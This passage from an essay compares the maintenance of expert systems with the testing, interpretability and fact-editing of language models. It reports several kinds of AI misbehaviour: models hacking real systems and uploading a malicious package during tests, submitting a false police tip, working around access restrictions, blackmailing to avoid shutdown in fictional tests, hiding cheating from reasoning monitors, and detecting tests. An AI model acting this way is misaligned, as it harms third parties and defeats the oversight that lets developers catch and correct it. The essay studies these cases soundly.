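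Learned models are much easier to test in bulk than expert systems were. MYCIN's evaluators had ten cases of meningitis and eight specialists to judge the prescriptions. A developer today can use one model to write thousands of cases, run a second model on them, and use a third to grade the results. They can also go back to the middle of a run, change one piece of evidence, and see whether the outcome changes.

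The record of how a learned model reached an answer is less reliable than MYCIN's trace. MYCIN's engine recorded each rule as it applied it, so a rule missing from the trace had played no part in the answer. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a trace, but it is more output from the same model, and the answer may depend on something the text leaves out.

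Test results are also harder to trust. MYCIN would have given the same advice for the same data whether the patient was real or invented by an examiner, because no rule checked for the difference. A language model may pick up signs that a situation is artificial. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, discusses a set of tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised them as tests. A perfect score obtained this way is poor evidence of how the model will behave outside tests.

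### Rudin and Lipton on readable models

Auditors would have fewer of these problems if developers built readable models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objects to explanations that are added to an unreadable model after training. Such an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model in 90 percent of cases, it misdescribes what the model did in the other 10 percent, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

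Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Her group's software learned a list of three rules from the same kind of records. The rules use only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, and they predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. A defence lawyer can read them in a minute and object to the use of sex. Rudin's approach would also expose faults like the asthma error in the pneumonia model.

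Zachary Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with ten inputs, three intermediate units and one output has 37 adjustable numbers, and anyone with a calculator could work out its answer for any set of inputs. Following XCON's 6,200 rules by hand through a single order might take days.

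Still, an engineer could say that one of XCON's rules about power supplies was wrong, but a doctor couldn't reject any of the network's 37 numbers in the same way, because none of them is a claim. So even a very long rule base is easier to dispute line by line, though a compact network may be easier to follow from input to answer.

Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions such as bail or hospital priority, where the data come in named columns like age and a short list of rules may work as well as any other model. Developers should try such a list first, even though readers can miss errors in a readable model, as the people pricing apartments did. But nobody has produced a short list of rules that can draft a contract or write software, and Yang cites Cyc as evidence that people cannot hand-build a symbolic system as broad as a language model. Anyone who wants a system that can do such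 tasks has to find errors in a model that nobody can read.

### Written reasoning is not a trace

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three organisations were affected. The models had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

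In their written reasoning, the models regularly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this conclusion and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model's reasoning contained repeated statements that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic's staff checked them in several ways:

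1. They restarted the model at various points in the run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it carried on with the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
2. They showed other copies of the model each result from the run on its own, without what had come before. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system.
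3. They asked the model follow-up questions. It admitted possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.
4. They examined the model's internal numbers, which suggested, though only weakly, that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

The first of these checks is the most informative. If the stated belief had been the reason for the attack, weakening the belief should have weakened the attack. MYCIN's traces pass the same kind of check. In the TEIRESIAS session, *Pseudomonas* disappeared from the list once the expert added the missing rule.

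Misleading reasoning can also cause developers' monitoring programs to miss bad behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they would have accepted its statements that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block actions during a run, reliably caught this behaviour.

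Developers can also make written reasoning less reliable by penalising what it reveals. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could sometimes pass by cheating, while a second model checked its reasoning for signs of this. When they penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model eventually learned to keep cheating without stating its intention. Anyone who counted only the admissions would have wrongly concluded that it was cheating less. Baker and colleagues advise against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

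The problem may grow as models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Written reasoning can still be useful. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly wrote that its target was a real company. It then assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the test network. Investigators found this mistake by reading the reasoning. They confirmed it by adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack, after which the model went ahead much less often. Compton and Jansen had noticed that human experts, too,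 justify a decision instead of reporting how they reached it. The experts' justifications were still useful, and a model's probably are too, provided someone tests them.

### Labelling the parts of a model

Digital's staff could read every rule in XCON but still lacked a full account of what the rules did together. This suggests that giving each part of a learned model a readable label will not by itself reveal how the whole model behaves. XCON is also at least a partial precedent for developers' lack of understanding of their own AI systems, which Amodei, who heads Anthropic, calls essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

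Even attaching the labels is difficult. At each step, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called an activation. The model has to represent far more concepts than the list has numbers, so, as Yang explains, it represents them as directions instead of giving each concept its own number. A list of 1,000 numbers allows only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it allows an enormous number that are nearly at right angles. Researchers call the meaningful directions features, and train separate programs to find them.

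Features can explain a fault that researchers already know about. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about the same as guessing. They traced the drop to a single feature connected with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Turning that feature down raised accuracy to 93 percent.

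This experiment is one of the clearest demonstrations of what access to a model's internals can do. But the researchers already knew the right answers and had chosen the sentence that caused the wrong ones. They started with a known error and looked for its cause, as TEIRESIAS did when an expert rejected a diagnosis, so the experiment does not show that someone browsing a list of labelled features would have discovered that the model withholds answers.

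A newer method produces whole sentences instead of labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works:

1. The researchers make two copies of the model they want to study.
2. The first copy receives an activation from the original model and writes a description of it.
3. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
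4. Training rewards the pair for reducing the difference between the rebuilt activation and the original.

A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the descriptions become more informative as training goes on. But training does not directly reward them for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle develop wording that helps with the rebuilding and misleads a person. The researchers therefore checked their main examples with independent methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the descriptions in an audit and found cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test, with no mention of this in its written output.

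Two leading research teams no longer make a complete account of a model their main goal. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Anthropic's team long aimed to break a model down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey writes that the team now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

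These changes fit what happened with XCON, but they do not prove that a complete account is impossible. Lindsey gives other reasons for the move, including the growing number of incidents to investigate.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and argues that a complete explanation of a language model cannot exist. Cheng reasons that a set of readable rules that fully described a language model would amount to an expert system, and that no such set can exist because expert systems have proved weaker than language models. But that history shows only that the rule bases people managed to write were weaker. Rules that fully described a language model would be exactly as capable as the model. There would probably be far too many for anyone to read, which is Lipton's point, but people might still be able to explain the particular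 behaviour that worries them. Cheng accepts that such limited research is worthwhile.

### Audits for planted flaws

Researchers can test whether access to a model's internals helps auditors by hiding a flaw in a model and asking people to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained a model on documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about, so it had in effect acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

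Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its hidden aim was. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it.

This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the team without access would still have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The successful teams also had two advantages at once. One was that they could search the training data for documents about reward models, which is a powerful method and requires no understanding of the model's internal numbers.

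In a larger study, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools could help, but the agent did best with tools that needed no access to the models' internals, especially those that used other models to generate varied questions. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not help the agent.

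Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained a better result for interpretability. Agents that could read their plain-language descriptions outperformed the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. This matters because the three successful teams in 2025 had both training data and access to the model's internals, so the two advantages could not be separated. Together, these audits suggest that access to a model's internals can help, but how much depends heavily on the tool and on how well the investigator uses it.

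Planted flaws are also easier to look for than real ones, because the auditors know there is something to find. Davis's demonstration of TEIRESIAS had a similar weakness, since he had deleted the missing rule himself. Anthropic routinely audited its models before release, but it concedes that these audits did not warn it of misalignment as severe as that in the hacking incidents. Its auditors tested the situations they had thought of, which did not include a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signals about whether the internet was real and no solution within its permitted limits.

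### Failures that give no sign

Some hospital alerts failed silently for years, and learned models probably have the same problem. If a model summarising a patient's record adds an allergy that the patient does not have, the patient may well object. But if it leaves out a real allergy, the summary still reads fluently and looks complete to a doctor who reads nothing else.

The bioweapon filters that Anthropic uses around its models provide a clearer example. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a failure that users had little reason to notice. Blocking harmless questions would have brought complaints, but when the filters are off, a conversation looks the same as one that never needed filtering. However, the fault lay in how people had deployed the filters, not in what a model had learned.

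False statements can also last a long time. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, note that readers can easily spot some of the falsehoods language models produce, while others look correct until someone checks them carefully. Actions, like omissions, can also go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip, posing as someone who might know about a case.

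The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and alerted the police on 7 October. The spam filter prevented any harm to an investigation, but it also meant that the people most likely to complain never saw the tip.

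This suggests a small correction to the lesson from hospital alerts. Omissions tend to last because usually nobody sees them, but an unseen action can last just as long. We don't yet have enough evidence to compare how long the two kinds of fault survive in learned models, because no one seems to have counted them as was done for the 68 alert faults.

Unlike hospitals, developers can give a model thousands of invented patient records that each contain an allergy, and count how many summaries leave it out. This makes omissions much easier to find, but only if someone thinks to test for that particular omission.

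### What developers found in their logs

Users and logs exposed most of the hospital alert faults that earlier checks had missed. Logs have been at least as important in the recent incidents with learned models. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had hacked outside systems. Two days later Anthropic began to review the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, and by 30 July it had found and published three incidents. Anthropic already had the evidence in its files, but did not search for it until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

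The search covered about 141,000 transcripts, and the three incidents accounted for six runs. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding one of the six. Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts, and the agents missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent research group, and then found a fourth incident, from January.

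The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A program picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million. Only a program can search on this scale, but Claude may share some of the blind spots of the models it is reviewing. The first stage is less exposed to this problem, because a web address can be identified regardless of what the model has written about simulations.

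Anthropic found the unintended actions that it reported in October in a similar way, through an internal review. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites, as in Philadelphia.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
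- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considered these much less serious than the hacking incidents. It described most of them as persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Searching the logs for successful tasks would not have distinguished these runs from good ones, because the model often achieved its goal.

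Deliberate testing has also found serious faults. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A fault this common is easy to find once testers have the right exercise. At the same rate, they would have had about a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs.

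Testers can also search more widely for situations that cause trouble. Researchers at Anthropic devise simulated deployments in which an AI agent's failure would do harm, then run models through them with an open-source tool called Petri. This has exposed concerning behaviour in a range of models. After the hacking incidents, the company built simulations of them. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. But the newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

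| Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests | A review of logs, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| An earlier break-in, from January 2026 | A search of logs that the first review had missed |
| Unsanctioned actions in nine British test runs | Testing by an outside body |
| The false tip to the Philadelphia police | An internal review, 72 days later |
| Contractors using Claude Mythos Preview without permission | A tip from outside the company |

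These five cases are too few, and too dependent on what one company chose to publish, to give reliable proportions. As in the hospitals, nobody found any of the faults by inspecting the system's contents. Anthropic used interpretability after the faults were found, to investigate what the models had been doing. Testing seems to matter more than it did for the hospital alerts, although the count of alert faults left out most of those that testers had caught before release.

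Searching logs works only if the logs are complete. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. But an agent that had done so would be much less likely to appear there, and Lindsey writes that AI systems have already tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

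## Correcting errors in learned models

When one of XCON's rules was wrong, Digital's maintainers could edit it, although the change might interfere with other rules. Someone who finds a false statement in a language model's answers has no such rule to edit. They can alter the model's parameters directly, train it further, or leave it unchanged and supply the correct fact from outside.

Knowledge editing is the direct method of correcting an error in a learned model. It is the closest equivalent to editing a single rule in an expert system, so it is a good test of whether local repair is any easier in a learned model.

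### How an edit changes one fact

Suppose a model's training data ended before July 2024, when Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. The model still names Sunak. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the usual way to correct such a fact:

1. Researchers find the layers of the model that most influence the answer. In practice they often reuse layers that earlier work identified, such as layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3, a model with eight billion adjustable numbers.
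2. The editing program records the list of numbers that reaches one of these layers when the model reads the last word of "United Kingdom". This list is called the key, k. The layer multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to produce another list, the value, which later layers use in forming the answer.
3. The program searches for a new value, v, that makes "Keir Starmer" the most likely answer.
4. It calculates a small change to W, so that the old key now produces the new value.
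5. Researchers test the edited model on several kinds of question.

| What the question tests | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The fact itself | Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | Keir Starmer |
| A paraphrase | Who heads the British government? | Keir Starmer |
| A consequence | Which party does the British prime minister belong to? | Labour (before: Conservative) |
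| A fact that should stay the same | Which party does Rishi Sunak belong to? | Conservative |

The arithmetic of the fourth step shows why an edit can have side effects. The correction needed is r = v − Wk, and the simplest change to the weights that achieves it is

Δ = r kᵀ / (k · k).

For any other key of the same length, this change shifts the value by r times the cosine of the angle between that key and k. If the key is at right angles to k, its value stays the same. If the cosine is 0.1, its value moves by a tenth of the correction, whatever fact the key belongs to. Editing methods therefore also use a sample of existing keys and look for a change that disturbs their values as little as possible.

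This calculation doesn't involve political parties, so the answer to the party question will change only if the model works it out from the new name. If the model has a separate route from "British prime minister" to "Conservative", the edit may not change that route.

The best-known early methods for editing facts in a language model are ROME (2022), which edits one fact at a time, and MEMIT (2023), which can edit thousands at once. Researchers now use them mainly as baselines for newer methods such as AlphaEdit (2025), which restricts the weight change to directions that don't alter the edited layer's outputs for a sample of existing inputs.

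### Whether the consequences follow

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses a similar example, in which an edited model can name the new prime minister but fails when asked about the prime minister's party. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how common such failures are by applying five editing methods to GPT-J, an older model with six billion adjustable numbers. On average, 63 percent of the facts that should have changed with an edit did, but so did 65 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. On the same benchmark, the five methods got the edited fact right 95 to 99 percent of the time, so testing only that fact would have missed the errors in related facts.

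The team's own method plans the changes to related facts together with the main edit, and declines edits that look too risky. On Llama 3, it scored 58 to 73 percent on three measures of whether an edit's consequences followed, compared with best earlier scores of 49 to 69 percent. But the method needs a list of the facts that depend on each edit, which a program produces by applying logical rules. About one in ten of the lists the team sampled contained a mistake. Repairing a learned model therefore depended on explicit rules, which somebody has to keep correct.

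Damage can also reach facts only remotely connected to the edit. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) followed chains of related facts and found that correct answers became wrong up to five links away from the updated fact. The larger models in the study had more of this long-range damage.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, explain some of these failures by proposing that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. They trained on 3,000 edits to find a single set of weights that they could switch off to undo many different edits. The set made up 4.5 to 15 percent of the edited layer, depending on the model and method. Switching it off made the model prefer its original answer for 68 to 82 percent of edits not used in training. The set contained nothing specific to those facts, so the original answers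 must have survived elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit adds a signal so strong that later layers attend to it at the expense of the old fact.

A ripple-down exception also leaves the old rule in place, but the engine tests the exception only where that rule applies. An edit to a model's weights has no such boundary, and the old answer can return. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes an edited model that answers one question correctly but reverts to the original answer when a carefully worded prompt asks for the same fact.

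Common test methods have also exaggerated how well editing works. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) examines tests that feed the model the correct answer word by word and ask it only for the next word. If the answer is "Keir Starmer" and the model gets "Keir" wrong, the test still supplies "Keir" before the model predicts "Starmer". In real use, the model has to continue from its own mistake. When the researchers removed this help, every editing method did worse, and the weakest methods lost the most.

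### After thousands of edits

A model in use would need a steady supply of corrections. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) collected 506,035 questions from changes and additions to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. That is about 3,350 a day, compared with 12 rule changes per working day for XCON. When the researchers applied these updates to a model one after another, the editing methods ROME and MEMIT ruined it within the first few hundred updates.

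Small side effects can add up quickly. If each of 2,000 edits pushed an unrelated value by 1 percent of its size in a random direction, the combined push would be about 45 percent (0.01 × √2000 ≈ 0.45). Liu and colleagues proved limits on how much the weights can grow. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for methods that treat each edit separately, but only with the logarithm of that number for methods that also protect earlier edits. Even so, when they applied edits to Llama 3 one at a time, both MEMIT and a version of AlphaEdit that protects earlier edits failed after about 2,000 edits.

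Making all the edits together worked far better, and the model was still usable after 10,000. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a way of adding edits one by one that gives the same result as making them all at once, at least when the program edits a single layer. They tested it on Qwen3-8B, using a standard collection of invented facts:

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
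| Edited facts answered correctly | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Paraphrased questions answered correctly | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The model did not collapse, which is an advance. But about half of the paraphrases failed, and most of the answers that should have stayed the same had changed within the first 1,000 edits. Results on a second collection were better after 10,000 edits, with 84.5 percent of paraphrases correct and 37.2 percent of unrelated answers preserved. A developer who looked only at the general knowledge test would have missed most of this damage.

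Other recent methods also last longer. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that earlier editing methods reduced a model's general language ability to almost nothing within about 4,000 edits, while a new one preserved most of it through 20,877. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that early edits can help later ones succeed, provided the program rescales each correction using running statistics from the previous ones. Collapse after a few thousand edits is therefore a fault of particular methods, and researchers have largely learned to avoid it. They have made less progress in handling the consequences and side effects of edits.

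Later training may also undo edits. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. In one case, an edited Llama 2 model gave the new answer to 93 percent of questions before fine-tuning. Afterwards it did so for 50 percent if the training adjusted only a small set of added weights, and 24 percent if it adjusted all the weights. The training data were common-sense reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. In a few cases, fine-tuning made previously failed edits work. The Boston hospital had a similar problem when a software upgrade broke alerts that nobody had edited.

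### Correcting facts by further training

Since training can undo an edit, developers might prefer to make the correction through training instead. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways of giving a model a new fact. It used false facts, such as a cake baking temperature of 450°F instead of 350°F, to tell whether an answer came from the new fact or from the model's earlier training.

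The first method stated the fact persuasively in the prompt. The model then used it in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven, but often abandoned it when a second model argued against it. AlphaEdit did poorly even on the related tasks. The most successful method trained the model on 40,000 varied documents, written by another model, in which the fact was true. The resulting model used the higher temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and usually defended it in an argument. This method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity.

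Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of a single description. But a fine-tuned model can sometimes repeat a new fact without being able to reason with it, which *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) calls the "Knowing–Using Gap". The 40,000 documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, are also a lot of material for one correction.

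### Correcting behaviour by further training

Many of the errors that worry developers are faults of behaviour, which can't be corrected by replacing a single fact. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on one such fault in the Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competing AI's work.

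The researchers first generated thousands of similar situations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests from 22 percent to only 15 percent. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in audits that covered other situations.

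The researchers then tried examples that looked quite different, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice and the model gave a careful answer in line with Anthropic's published principles for Claude. This training matched the best result on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a separate automated assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer against the principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

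Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is likely to "narrowly fix the symptom". Davis had seen this in the TEIRESIAS session, where a condition about the gut made the new rule fit one patient but might have excluded others. In a learned model, such training also means that a good test score is little evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

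The finding about reasons also has a parallel in MYCIN, whose rules were hard to maintain partly because they left out the medical reasons behind them. Including the reasons in training seems to help a model apply a correction to new situations, since behaviour improved on tests unlike the training examples.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a broader attempt. AI agents tried to correct ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and leaks of private information. An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again. For each fault, the agents worked with three to five different benchmarks, and the score for each was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

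(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40 to 85 percent would score 0.75. The researchers took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. This discouraged the agents from fitting one test at the expense of the others. For all ten faults, the best-ranked methods also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

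The corrections still had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its test's statistical uncertainty, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Correcting one fault can also worsen another, so when Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they made it work on all ten faults together and rejected any solution that significantly worsened any of them. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

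### Keeping the facts outside the model

Developers can keep facts that change often in a searchable store and leave the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, a program finds the most relevant entries and adds them to the prompt. To correct the prime minister's name, an editor changes one entry and can reread it to confirm that it is right.

Thede and colleagues compared such a store with knowledge editing on their half a million Wikidata questions, and the store did much better. It answered questions almost perfectly in their original wording and got 79 percent right when they were rephrased. It also left the model's other knowledge unchanged, although answers took up to twice as long.

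The store barely helped the models answer questions that needed two facts. The party question, for example, might require one entry that names the prime minister and another that gives Starmer's party. A search for "the British prime minister's party" may not find the second, because the question doesn't contain Starmer's name. In the study, the search found both entries for only 10 percent of such questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them. The models also did worse on older rephrased questions as the store grew, because new entries crowded the search results.

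Better search can help a model answer questions that take more than one step. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a store of 500 facts about drugs that fetches the facts for each step of a question separately. A model using it answered 15 of 19 two-step questions, compared with six when all 500 facts were in the prompt. Nineteen questions are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is large. *EngramEdit* (2026) instead puts the new facts in a lookup memory inside the model, which particular phrases activate. It did best when the model reasoned in writing before answering, probably because writing a name such as "Keir Starmer" activates the next fact the model needs.

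Even when the right facts are in the prompt, they may conflict with what the model learned in training. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng and Chen (2026) found that supplying updated facts can make a model's multi-step reasoning worse than supplying none, and that reasoning gets worse as more updated facts are supplied. Some models failed to use the new facts properly, and some reasoned badly even when they did.

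A store also needs the kind of upkeep that hand-built systems needed. If one entry names the new prime minister and another still gives the prime minister's party as Conservative, somebody has to notice the conflict or write a check that compares the entries. Entries need dates, sources and people who follow the news, much as QMR's disease profiles needed people who read the journals. If the search misses a corrected entry, the model may answer fluently from its old training, and the user sees nothing wrong. A log of fetched entries would help to trace the error, but it would show only what the model received, not whether the model used it.

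### Which repair habits carry over

Maintainers of learned models have good reason to keep old cases and rerun them after every correction, as the users of ripple-down rules did. They should keep some cases out of training, because a model can learn to pass the ones it trains on while the underlying fault remains. They should also keep a written list of corrections, since later training may erase them and someone will need to know what to restore.

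Correcting a whole class of error also works better than correcting one example. Hospital analysts who found one drug list that mixed tablets with eye drops could search every rule for the same mistake. A learned model has no such rules to search, so developers have to produce varied examples of the fault and check the correction on other examples that look different.

Ripple-down rules limit the effects of a repair, but this ability does not carry over to learned models. A change to a model's weights may affect any answer, and no known method can list in advance the ones at risk. Developers therefore have to run the full set of tests even after a small correction. The results on facts that should have stayed the same suggest that general tests of ability will miss much of the damage.

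## Checking rules and formal models written by AI

A searchable store moves some changeable facts out of a language model and into a form that people can read. Some researchers propose moving much more, by writing down rules, definitions and models of the world explicitly, as the builders of expert systems did, but with AI doing most of the writing.

*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a workshop of more than 50 researchers. Chaudhri and colleagues want an open body of knowledge that people can examine and verify. They think explicit rules work better than learning from data where the rules already exist, or where a task needs high accuracy and transparency, as in calculating income tax. They think language models could draft the knowledge, interview experts and translate documents into logic, but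 they consider human oversight indispensable.

The best argument for this plan is cost. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years to build. If AI can write a rule base in days, the money saved can go to checking it. Unlike a learned model, a rule base consists of separate statements that a specialist can reject, a program can compare and an editor can correct. AI can also record information that MYCIN left out, such as a source for every rule. If Colorado's programmers had needed a citation for every condition, a reviewer might have noticed that the income and asset limits in the Medicaid rule for cancer patients had no source.

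### A knowledge base about Plato

*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) describes a system that produces a knowledge base in Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules.

1. The user chooses a topic, such as Plato, and sets two limits: how many related concepts to request each time, and how many steps to go outward from the topic.
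2. A program asks a language model for the related concepts and the relations between them.
3. It turns the reply into Prolog facts, for example that Plato founded the Academy, and keeps the model's explanations as comments.
4. It repeats the request for each new concept until it reaches the limits, removes duplicates and checks the syntax.
5. An expert reads the file and corrects the errors.

To measure accuracy, Garrido-Merchán and Puente generated files of nearly 300 lines on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. They drew ten random lines from each and compared them with encyclopedias and academic sources. Two of the 250 lines sampled from Claude Sonnet 3.7 were wrong. One had a badly formed year in a statement about Thomas Aquinas, and the other had a relation that referred back to itself. GPT-4.1 made one error in 250 lines.

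A program also compared 76 of GPT-4.1's facts with Wikidata. It confirmed only 36 and appeared to contradict 26, but 24 of the apparent contradictions were false alarms. For instance, it looked up the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play and found that Shakespeare was not the author. The program could not settle the other 14 facts, mostly because Wikidata did not contain the relation. Of the 62 facts it could compare, 60 (96.8 percent) were right. Unlike COVER, the program had an outside source to check against, but it produced 12 false alarms for every possible error.

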